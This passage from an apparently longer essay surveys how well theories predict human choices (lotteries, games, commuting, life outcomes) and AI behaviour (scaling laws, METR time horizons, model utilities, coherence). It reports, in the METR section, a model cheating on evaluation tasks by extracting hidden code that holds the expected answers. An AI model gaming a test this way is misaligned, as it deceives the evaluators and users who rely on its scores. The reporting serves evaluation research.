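
completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − smallest possible error)

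The naive error is the error of a simple guess. The smallest possible error is the error that would remain if someone knew exactly how people behave, on average, in each situation that can be told apart in the data. If the naive error is 0.25, the model's error 0.13 and the smallest possible error 0.12, the model reduces the error by 0.12 out of a possible 0.13, so it is 92% complete.

A model with this score can still often be wrong about individual people. Suppose 86% of the passengers who run for the last train get into the nearest carriage, and a forecaster knows nothing else about them. If the nearest carriage counts as 1 and any other as 0, the error is the squared difference between the forecast and what each passenger does. A forecast of 50% always has an error of 0.25. The best forecast is 86%, with an average error of 0.86 × 0.14² + 0.14 × 0.86² = 0.12. A model that gives 76% has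 an average error of 0.86 × 0.24² + 0.14 × 0.76² = 0.13, which makes it 92% complete. Someone who uses either the model or the best forecast to bet on each passenger's carriage will always choose the nearest one and lose 14% of the time.

Completeness also depends on what the forecaster knows. If he learned which exit each passenger uses at their destination, the smallest possible error would fall, and the same model might be far from complete.

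### Prices for gambles and first moves in games

In a working version of *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 lotteries with two possible results, the students stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to the lottery. The naive guess was the lottery's average payout. To estimate the smallest possible error, the researchers predicted each answer using other students' average answer for the same lottery.

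| Prediction | Average squared error | Square root | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 10.2 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 10.0 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 8.2 | 95% |
| Average answer of other students | 65.58 | 8.1 | 100% |

Expected utility did badly here because the utility curve that best fitted the answers was almost a straight line, so the theory's predictions hardly differed from the average payout.

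Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, makes two changes. It values gains and losses from a starting point rather than total wealth, and it replaces each probability p with a weight. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues used, the weight is

w(p) = δp<sup>γ</sup> / [δp<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>]

where δ and γ are numbers estimated from the data. With the Zurich estimates, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 5% chance of the first prize has a weight of about 10%, and a 95% chance has a weight of about 70%. The theory's value curves for money were again nearly straight, so almost all of the improvement came from the weights.

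The typical error was still 8.2, compared with 10.2 for the naive guess, so a score of 95% does not imply the precision of physics. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between students, which a model cannot predict if it gives everyone the same answer. The score is also partly due to the theory's four adjustable numbers. *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) argues that a good theory should also rule out patterns that people might have shown but don't. Prospect theory can fit many conceivable patterns of answers to lotteries with two prizes, so its success with them is less impressive than the same score would be for a theory that fits fewer patterns.

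Another problem is that researchers usually choose a theory's adjustable numbers after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that averages a theory's error over the values those numbers might take, weighting each value by the probability the theory gives it. A theory that allows many badly fitting values therefore scores lower than it would with only its best ones. This is closer to the standard in physics, where researchers weigh the carts before a collision instead of choosing the masses afterwards to fit the result.

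Fudenberg and colleagues also studied how people play a game for the first time. In each game, two players choose one of three actions without knowing what the other will do. In one example, the first player's payoffs against the opponent's three possible actions are:

| First player's action | Opponent's first | Opponent's second | Opponent's third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Second | 20 | 80 | 0 |
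| Third | 30 | 100 | 60 |

The model they tested assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason, but for every game in the data it predicted the action that does best against an opponent who chooses at random. Here the three actions would earn 40, 33 and 63 on average against such an opponent, so the model predicts the third. If both players chose the second, each would get 80, but that requires them to trust each other.

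Random guessing is wrong two times in three. In the 359 games where no action was always worse than another, the model was wrong 49% of the time and the smallest possible error was 41%, so it achieved 68% of the possible improvement over guessing, a measure called completeness. In games where one action did much better than the others against a random opponent, the model was wrong 28% of the time, the smallest possible error was 27%, and its completeness was 97%. How good the model looks therefore depends heavily on the choice of games. A neural network trained on more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 games has since predicted people's choices better than leading theories of strategic behaviour.

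People were much harder to explain when they tried to write down random sequences of coin tosses. They tend to avoid long runs of heads or tails, but the best theory of this tendency that was tested was only 24% complete.

### Choosing between gambles

Prospect theory did worse when researchers collected larger and more varied data. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study in *Science* in which people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose between pairs of gambles. Its data set, choices13k, covers more than 13,000 different pairs (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024, *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*). An earlier laboratory data set covered only 150.

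Peterson and colleagues tested expected utility and prospect theory by having neural networks search for the curves for money and probability that best fit people's choices between gambles, so neither theory could fail merely because someone had picked the wrong formula. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, both theories still left a large amount of variation unexplained. The least restricted network, in which a prize's value could depend on everything else in both gambles, was the most accurate. People seemed to mix several strategies, and the mixture depended on details such as the largest prize and how much the prizes varied.

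*To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021) concludes that the main fault of the popular theories is assuming that people evaluate each option by itself. This is a serious problem for the hope that utility will work like mass. If the taxi's value to the woman at the station changes when someone offers her a third way home, her friend cannot measure it once and use it in every later prediction.

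Competitions provide a stricter test, because the entrants have to predict choices that they have not seen. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, gave researchers the results for 210 pairs of gambles and asked them to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. They scored each model by how many people someone would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model did. The average of n people has a squared error of about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance between people, so a model with a squared error of e is worth about

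n = σ² / e

people. The winning model was worth 23.7.

The winner combined machine learning with BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological theory that had been the most successful in an earlier competition. The second-place entry, which relied heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning, scored 22.7, and the difference between it and the winner could easily have been due to chance. The only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2 and came sixteenth out of twenty.

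Plonsky and colleagues then compared BEAST with older theories on the problems that best suited the older theories, those where people knew all the probabilities and had not yet seen any results. BEAST's predictions of how many people would choose each option were typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The better of two versions of prospect theory was wrong by 14 points. The other was wrong by 37, because it allowed no random variation in people's choices and so had to predict that everybody would choose the same option.

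Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* that prospect theory differs from BEAST mainly in assuming that people believe the odds they read. In BEAST, people doubt the odds, recall similar situations and choose what worked best in those. Suppose someone can take 3 pounds for certain or a 10% chance of 32 pounds. The gamble pays 3.20 pounds on average, and prospect theory usually gives small probabilities extra weight, which makes the gamble look better still. But someone who recalls five similar gambles has a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of remembering only losses, and will then take the 3 pounds.

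Erev helped develop BEAST and organise the competitions, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But the entrants could use any assumptions they liked, and the organisers published the 60 new problems only after the deadline. The result is therefore better evidence than a theory's fit to data its inventors had already seen. In the published version of the competition paper, Plonsky and colleagues (2025) report that the winning combination also predicted two large data sets better than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of other psychological models.

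### One model for many experiments

Choices between gambles are a very small part of human behaviour. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict what people do in almost any experiment that can be described in words. They further trained Llama 3.1, a large language model, on written records of 160 experiments in which over 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices.

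Centaur is a version of the language model Llama with extra training on people's choices in psychology experiments. It is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made, so a perfect predictor would score 0. On people who were not in its training data, Centaur scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Since e<sup>−0.44</sup> = 0.64 and e<sup>−0.56</sup> = 0.57, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on several types of experiment that were not in its training data, which smaller models did not do consistently.

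This is an improvement, and no earlier model covered so much. But a typical probability of 64% is still far from certainty, and Centaur uses 70 billion adjustable numbers to reach it, which makes it more like a very large table of human habits than a short theory of agents.

Binz and colleagues proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal workings became more closely related to human brain activity during training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. A tide table, for example, can be accurate without containing anything about gravity. When the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory, it could repeat lists of up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Centaur's input also includes each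 participant's earlier choices. People often repeat their choices, so some of its accuracy may come from recognising repetition, which requires no understanding of the task.

### New people and new problems

A physicist who learns the law of momentum from steel carts can apply it to wooden ones. Thomas and colleagues tested whether models of choice transfer in the same way between the laboratory data and choices13k, a much larger online data set. One network trained on the laboratory data was typically wrong by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but by about 17 on the online ones. Networks trained on choices13k also predicted laboratory choices less accurately than online ones.

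The online participants had split their choices more evenly than the laboratory participants, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some of them were simply guessing. If 95% of attentive people choose the better gamble and a fifth of the participants choose at random, the overall share choosing it falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Adding guessing and other random variation to the network trained on laboratory data explained more than half of the difference between the data sets. The network trained on online data, which had seemed to capture how people choose, had therefore partly learned how inattentive those participants were.

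*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared expected utility and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, using the prices people gave for gambles in 44 groups of participants from 14 earlier papers. One of the machine-learning methods was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions learned from data.

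When the researchers trained and tested the models on the same group, both machine-learning methods narrowly beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times. They then trained each model on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the smallest error any model achieved when fitted directly to the second group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, which usually did fine but sometimes failed badly.

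An example from the paper shows why. Suppose people say that an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing is worth 3 dollars to them. An expected utility model can learn from this how cautious they are, while a decision tree can learn to predict 3. They are then offered a 10% chance of 20 dollars and a 90% chance of 10 dollars. The expected utility model predicts just under 11, because it can't value a gamble below its worst prize. The tree still predicts 3. If people say 11, the expected utility model is almost exactly right and the tree is wrong by 8 dollars.

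The economic theories lost their advantage when only the people changed. Andrews and colleagues looked separately at samples from 30 countries, where participants had considered almost identical lists of gambles, and all the methods made errors of about the same size. This suggests that the theories capture some of how gambles relate to one another, but not what makes people in one country more cautious than people in another. Capturing those relations is a modest example of what a theory of agents is supposed to do, although the participants' degree of caution still has to be measured.

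### Whole lives

Laboratory choices take seconds, and the experimenter controls almost everything that matters. The largest test of predictions about whole lives was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a survey that followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. The 160 teams of researchers received data collected up to age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job (summarised in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, 2025).

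Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction would have an R² of 1. The best were only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to an 11% reduction in the typical error, because √0.8 is about 0.89, and an R² of 0.05 corresponds to a reduction of less than 3%. The teams had thousands of facts about each family and used sophisticated machine learning, but the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

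These scores don't measure how complete the models were. In the Zurich experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues could estimate the smallest possible error because many students had considered the same lottery. No two families in the survey match on all the thousands of characteristics recorded, so researchers can't make the same estimate by comparing the outcomes of identical families. The teams may have predicted poorly because they missed patterns in the data or because the patterns weren't there.

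To find out more, researchers went back and talked to some of the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of them, and published the final version of the study in 2024. They combined the interviews with a standard way of dividing up prediction error. If X is the recorded information about a family, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction, then

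average squared error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])²

The first term is the variation in outcomes among families that look identical in the data. The second measures how far the prediction is from the true average for such families. Better algorithms and data on more families can shrink only the second term. If two children have the same records at nine, and one of them loses a parent at twelve, no algorithm could have told them apart using those records. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

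Interviews with 40 families can reveal what kinds of events surveys miss, but not how much of the error each kind causes. An interviewer who already knows how a life turned out can nearly always find something that seems to explain it. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) makes it less likely that the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. It tested predictions of hundreds of life outcomes using rich data collected over many years, and found low predictability across a broad range of them. Machine learning again did little better than a simple procedure.

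This failure comes partly from a lack of facts about people's circumstances, as Mill expected. Even a theory that perfectly predicted how a mother would respond to losing her job could not predict whether her employer would go bankrupt.

### Commuters and random traders

Mill also expected large groups to be easier to predict than their members, and a well-known transport forecast supports him. In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was about to open a new railway called BART. The economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed several hundred commuters before the trains ran and estimated how much each minute of travel and each dollar of cost mattered to their choices. They then treated the railway as a new combination of times and costs. In McFadden's model, the probability that a commuter chooses option i is

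P(i) = e<sup>V<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>V<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>V<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

where V<sub>i</sub> is a score based on the option's time, cost and other features. If driving scores 2.0, the bus 0.5 and the train −0.4, the model gives them probabilities of 76%, 17% and 7%. The forecaster can thus predict the use of a train that nobody has ever taken.

McFadden's group predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden later admitted that the group had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error. One success can't establish how reliable his method is. Andrews and colleagues point out that the periods before and after a change such as BART's opening are unlikely to be comparable samples. Their way of estimating errors would work only with a collection of similar forecasts and their outcomes.

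The formula also has a well-known flaw. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half of its buses blue. If people don't care about the colour, half should still drive. But the formula treats the blue bus as a new option with the same score as the other two, so it predicts that only a third will drive.

Even a perfect forecast of BART's share would not have shown which commuters would take it. A commuter with a 30% chance of taking the train, several times the average, would still probably travel some other way. With 10,000 commuters who choose independently, chance moves BART's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the forecast's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the average probabilities are right. The same averaging makes gases predictable, but it fails if commuters copy one another or change their plans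 because of the forecast.

Markets can be predictable for another reason. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported an experiment in which computer programs traded by making random bids and offers. The programs had no goals, memory or strategy, but in some of the markets a budget rule prevented buyers from paying more than an item was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it had cost them.

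Suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 4 pounds, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. The greatest possible gain is (10 − 2) + (8 − 5) = 11 pounds. A market's efficiency is the share of this gain that the traders achieve. Without the rule against trading at a loss, the buyer who values the item at 4 might buy from the seller whose cost is 9, which would waste 5 pounds. With the rule, every trade must produce a gain, but the traders can still pair up badly. If the buyer at 4 trades with the seller at 2, and the buyer at 10 with the seller at 5, the total gain is only 7 pounds, or 64% of the maximum. However, the buyer at 4 can never bid above 4, so buyers with higher limits will usually outbid them.

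In Gode and Sunder's five markets, the random traders who obeyed the rule achieved between 97% and nearly 100% of the possible gains, about as much as human traders did. Without the rule, random traders achieved between about 50% and 90%. But the computer scientist Dave Cliff later showed that the prices random traders pay can be far from those that economic theory predicts, depending on how the buyers' values and sellers' costs are distributed.

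Someone who knew only the rules of these markets could therefore have predicted their efficiency quite accurately without being able to predict a single bid. The prediction would have been correct whether the traders were shrewd or random, so its success would not have supported any theory of how traders think. McFadden's forecast is better evidence for a theory of agents, because it relied on how commuters weigh time against money and would have failed if his group had mismeasured that tradeoff.

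## How accurately the behaviour of AI systems is predicted

The 2018 debate was mainly about artificial agents, which researchers can test in ways they can't test people. Nobody could open BART a second time to check McFadden's method, but AI researchers can give the same task to a thousand identical copies of a program, change a word in the instructions and try again, and record every number inside the program while it works. In principle, they can even predict a program's behaviour exactly by first running a copy with the same inputs and random numbers. But a copy leaves nothing out, so it isn't a theory of the program, just as a second solar system wouldn't be a theory of the planets. If the main obstacles to a science of agents have been that researchers couldn't repeat experiments exactly or see inside the agents, short descriptions should predict AI systems better than they predict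 people.

### Scaling laws

The best predictions are about how well language models predict text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Centaur's scores used the same measure, with people's choices in place of tokens. When engineers enlarge a model or train it on more text, its loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law.

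In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because even a perfect reader can't always know the next word. DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. For roughly the same amount of computation, the team could train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives that one 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. They trained it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests, although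 it was a quarter of the size.

This was a real forecast, because the formula was fitted to models with at most 16 billion weights. In 2023 OpenAI also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The formula's constants are less certain than the shape of its curve. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI found that Hoffmann's published constants fitted his data poorly. Their corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but by half as much.

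Scaling laws are smooth partly because, like the gas laws, they describe averages. The loss averages a model's results over an enormous number of tokens and leaves out what the tokens were about. By Hoffmann's formula, the typical probability of the correct token rises from e<sup>−1.993</sup> = 13.6% for Gopher to e<sup>−1.936</sup> = 14.4% for Chinchilla, but those numbers don't show which model is better at chemistry. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the physicist Ganguli (2026) calls scaling laws predictable but writes that scientists barely understand what AI systems can do or where they fail.

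### Scores on particular tasks

Companies want to know what a model will be able to do, so researchers have looked for similar laws for test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

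The abilities of AI systems are hard to predict partly because steady improvement on individual tokens can look like a sudden new ability. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time, independently, will complete 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 11% of such tasks. At 90% per token it will complete 35%, and at 99% it will complete 90%. Scoring each token separately removes this effect, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that a careful choice of score reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. On some tasks bigger models do worse, and on others scores fall and then recover as models grow.

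The same paper describes a more encouraging result from 2025, that loss corresponds to ability across models of different sizes and designs as long as they all train on the same data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that two models that used equal amounts of computation can perform differently if their data differ. The training text is therefore a measured input, like the permittivity in Filan's comparison with electromagnetism, though nobody knows how to express a trillion words as one number, as engineers can with permittivity.

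*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network was trained on the histories of publicly available models. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. The paper argues that no simple family of curves can cover all the ways scores change, so the network's success is better evidence that abilities are predictable than that they obey simple laws.

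Even a perfect forecast of a model's test score would not predict which questions the model will get wrong. A score of 80% on a test of 500 questions means 100 wrong answers, but they could be to any 100 of the questions.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tries to place different abilities on one scale. Its researchers took a large set of software tasks and timed skilled people doing them, or estimated the time where they had no reliable measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits the curve

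P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>]

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on where the line starts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, its update of January 2026, METR (2026) gave three doubling times. It also estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic. Extending each trend from there for a year gives very different forecasts:

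| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

All three forecasts are above 16 hours, where METR considers measurements with this set of tasks unreliable, so the set could not show which forecast was right.

The results also depend on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Switching to a new set of 228 tasks and new testing software raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the new set, and estimated how long people would take on the rest.

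METR (2026) published an analysis of its own method in March. Changing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve gives a capable model a near-certain chance of completing very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint, which is the time horizon, towards longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online lowered the same model's horizon to about 7 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the official margin of error as 5 to 66 hours, a range that includes all of these figures.

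One result of the analysis supports a simple law. METR left out groups of related tasks and predicted each model's results on them from its other results. The most accurate of the curves it tried was one of the simplest, in which each model has its own horizon but all share the same β. So one number for each model and one for each task do help predict results on new tasks.

They are much less informative about any particular task. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Someone who had watched it attempt these tasks could therefore predict the outcome of most of them with near certainty. The horizon gives odds near 50% for all of them because it doesn't account for what makes some tasks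 harder for GPT-5 than others of similar length.

The estimated horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, depends on how cheating is counted, a problem that physicists don't have when they measure the motion of a cart. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In its June report, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if the attempts that involved cheating are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. More data would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to count cheating, which depends on the question. An employer who wants the work done honestly should treat it as failure, while someone worried about what the model could break into might not.

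Longer tasks would address part of this, and METR has since added some. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

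### From test tasks to real work

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, as METR's curve implies, but the kind of task made a bigger difference. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models and 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished ones.

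Time horizons measured in tests transfer badly to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after some adjustments, and nine minutes from Google's. Extrapolations from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured, because an expert who already knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers took. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Thomas and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they moved models of human choice from the laboratory to the internet.

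Growth rates can change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the year's progress. METR thinks that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic using AI in its own research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. If the estimate is roughly right, the doubling time is less like a physical constant than like a company's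 growth rate, which can change when the company works differently.

### Preferences

Abilities limit what an agent can do, but predicting what it will do also requires knowing its goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have a utility function, which is the quantity that should carry over from one choice to another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

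P(x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.7, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The researchers named the outcomes in advance, so the test could have failed. A model that chose by tossing coins would have cyclic preferences among a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Utilities fitted to some of the answers also predicted other answers, and did so better for larger models. As models improved, the utilities of lotteries came closer to the expected utility of their prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a linear formula could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. For the largest models, this worked nearly as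 well as fitting utilities directly to the answers.

This is good evidence that large models answer such questions consistently on average, but the averaging hides some inconsistency. *Utility Engineering* asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent, even though its answers depended entirely on the order. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the values language models express in surveys vary greatly with the format of the questions. The fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the paper notes that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. It is therefore unclear which answer would better predict how GPT-4o would allocate medicine.

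Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities predict less restricted choices. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the answer with the model's utilities for all the paintings. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. This is far better than guessing among many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict more than a third of the choices, even though they had been measured on the same options. The models also only stated their choices, and the study did not show that the utilities predict what a model does when it works on a task with real tools.

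### Pursuing a given goal

Users usually give an AI agent its goal, so an observer may know the goal but not how consistently the agent pursues it. Poor results alone can't show that an agent pursues its goal inconsistently, because it may simply lack skill. Everitt and colleagues therefore measured skills separately in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested models on the parts of a task, worked out how well each model would score on the whole task if it used all its skills, and compared that with its actual score. If a model could score 80 points with its skills but scores 60, it is not using them fully.

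Most models did not use their full ability. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and telling the models to try harder changed it only moderately. Goal-directedness is therefore a promising quantity to measure, because it seems to be a property of the model and not just of the task. However, it predicts only how much of its ability a model will use, and not which steps the model will take.

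*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changed an agent's surroundings to see when its behaviour stopped fitting its goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with goals that required it to achieve something else first. But harder versions of the task and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An observer who assumed the agent was pursuing its stated goal would often have predicted its behaviour correctly, but would also have needed to know what else was in its surroundings.

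### Systematic and random errors

Failures matter for prediction because a system can fail in a consistent way or in a different way each time. Suppose two programs estimate a distance that is really 10 metres. One always answers 13. The other answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but anyone who has studied the first program can predict its next mistake exactly. Statisticians separate the two cases with the equation

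average squared error = bias² + variance

where bias is the difference between the average answer and the truth, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. The first program's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used versions of this equation to study language models, running each model on the same question at least 30 times. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Their tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about a model's own attitudes to safety. In every case, models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions explains only part of this. When the researchers split a model's attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were clearly more incoherent,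 though about as accurate.

Size had a mixed effect on coherence. In one family of models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, less coherent, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance were both smaller in larger networks, but bias shrank much faster, meaning that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

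Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more predictable. If a small model has an error of 0.40 and half of that is variance, its variance is 0.20. If a larger model has an error of 0.10 and 80% of that is variance, its variance is 0.08. The larger model is more incoherent, but its answers vary less. The study suggests that knowing the goal of a better model will often be little help in predicting how it fails at long tasks, but it doesn't show that better models are harder to predict overall.

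Averaging can remove much of the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as it is for independent collisions in a gas. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as deleting or keeping a file can't be averaged. The results also depend on the tasks having a clear target and, in the researchers' view, on training having rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Such a model's failures would be more predictable, at least to someone who knew what its training had rewarded.

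## Agents that react to predictions or outperform their predictor

Almost none of the people and AI systems in these tests saw the forecasts about themselves. McFadden's commuters, for example, did not read his forecast before choosing between car and train. An agent that learns of a forecast may act differently because of it, so even a well-founded forecast can turn out wrong. Forecasts can also fail when an agent is better at a task than the forecaster, because it may do things the forecaster would never have thought of.

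### Published forecasts

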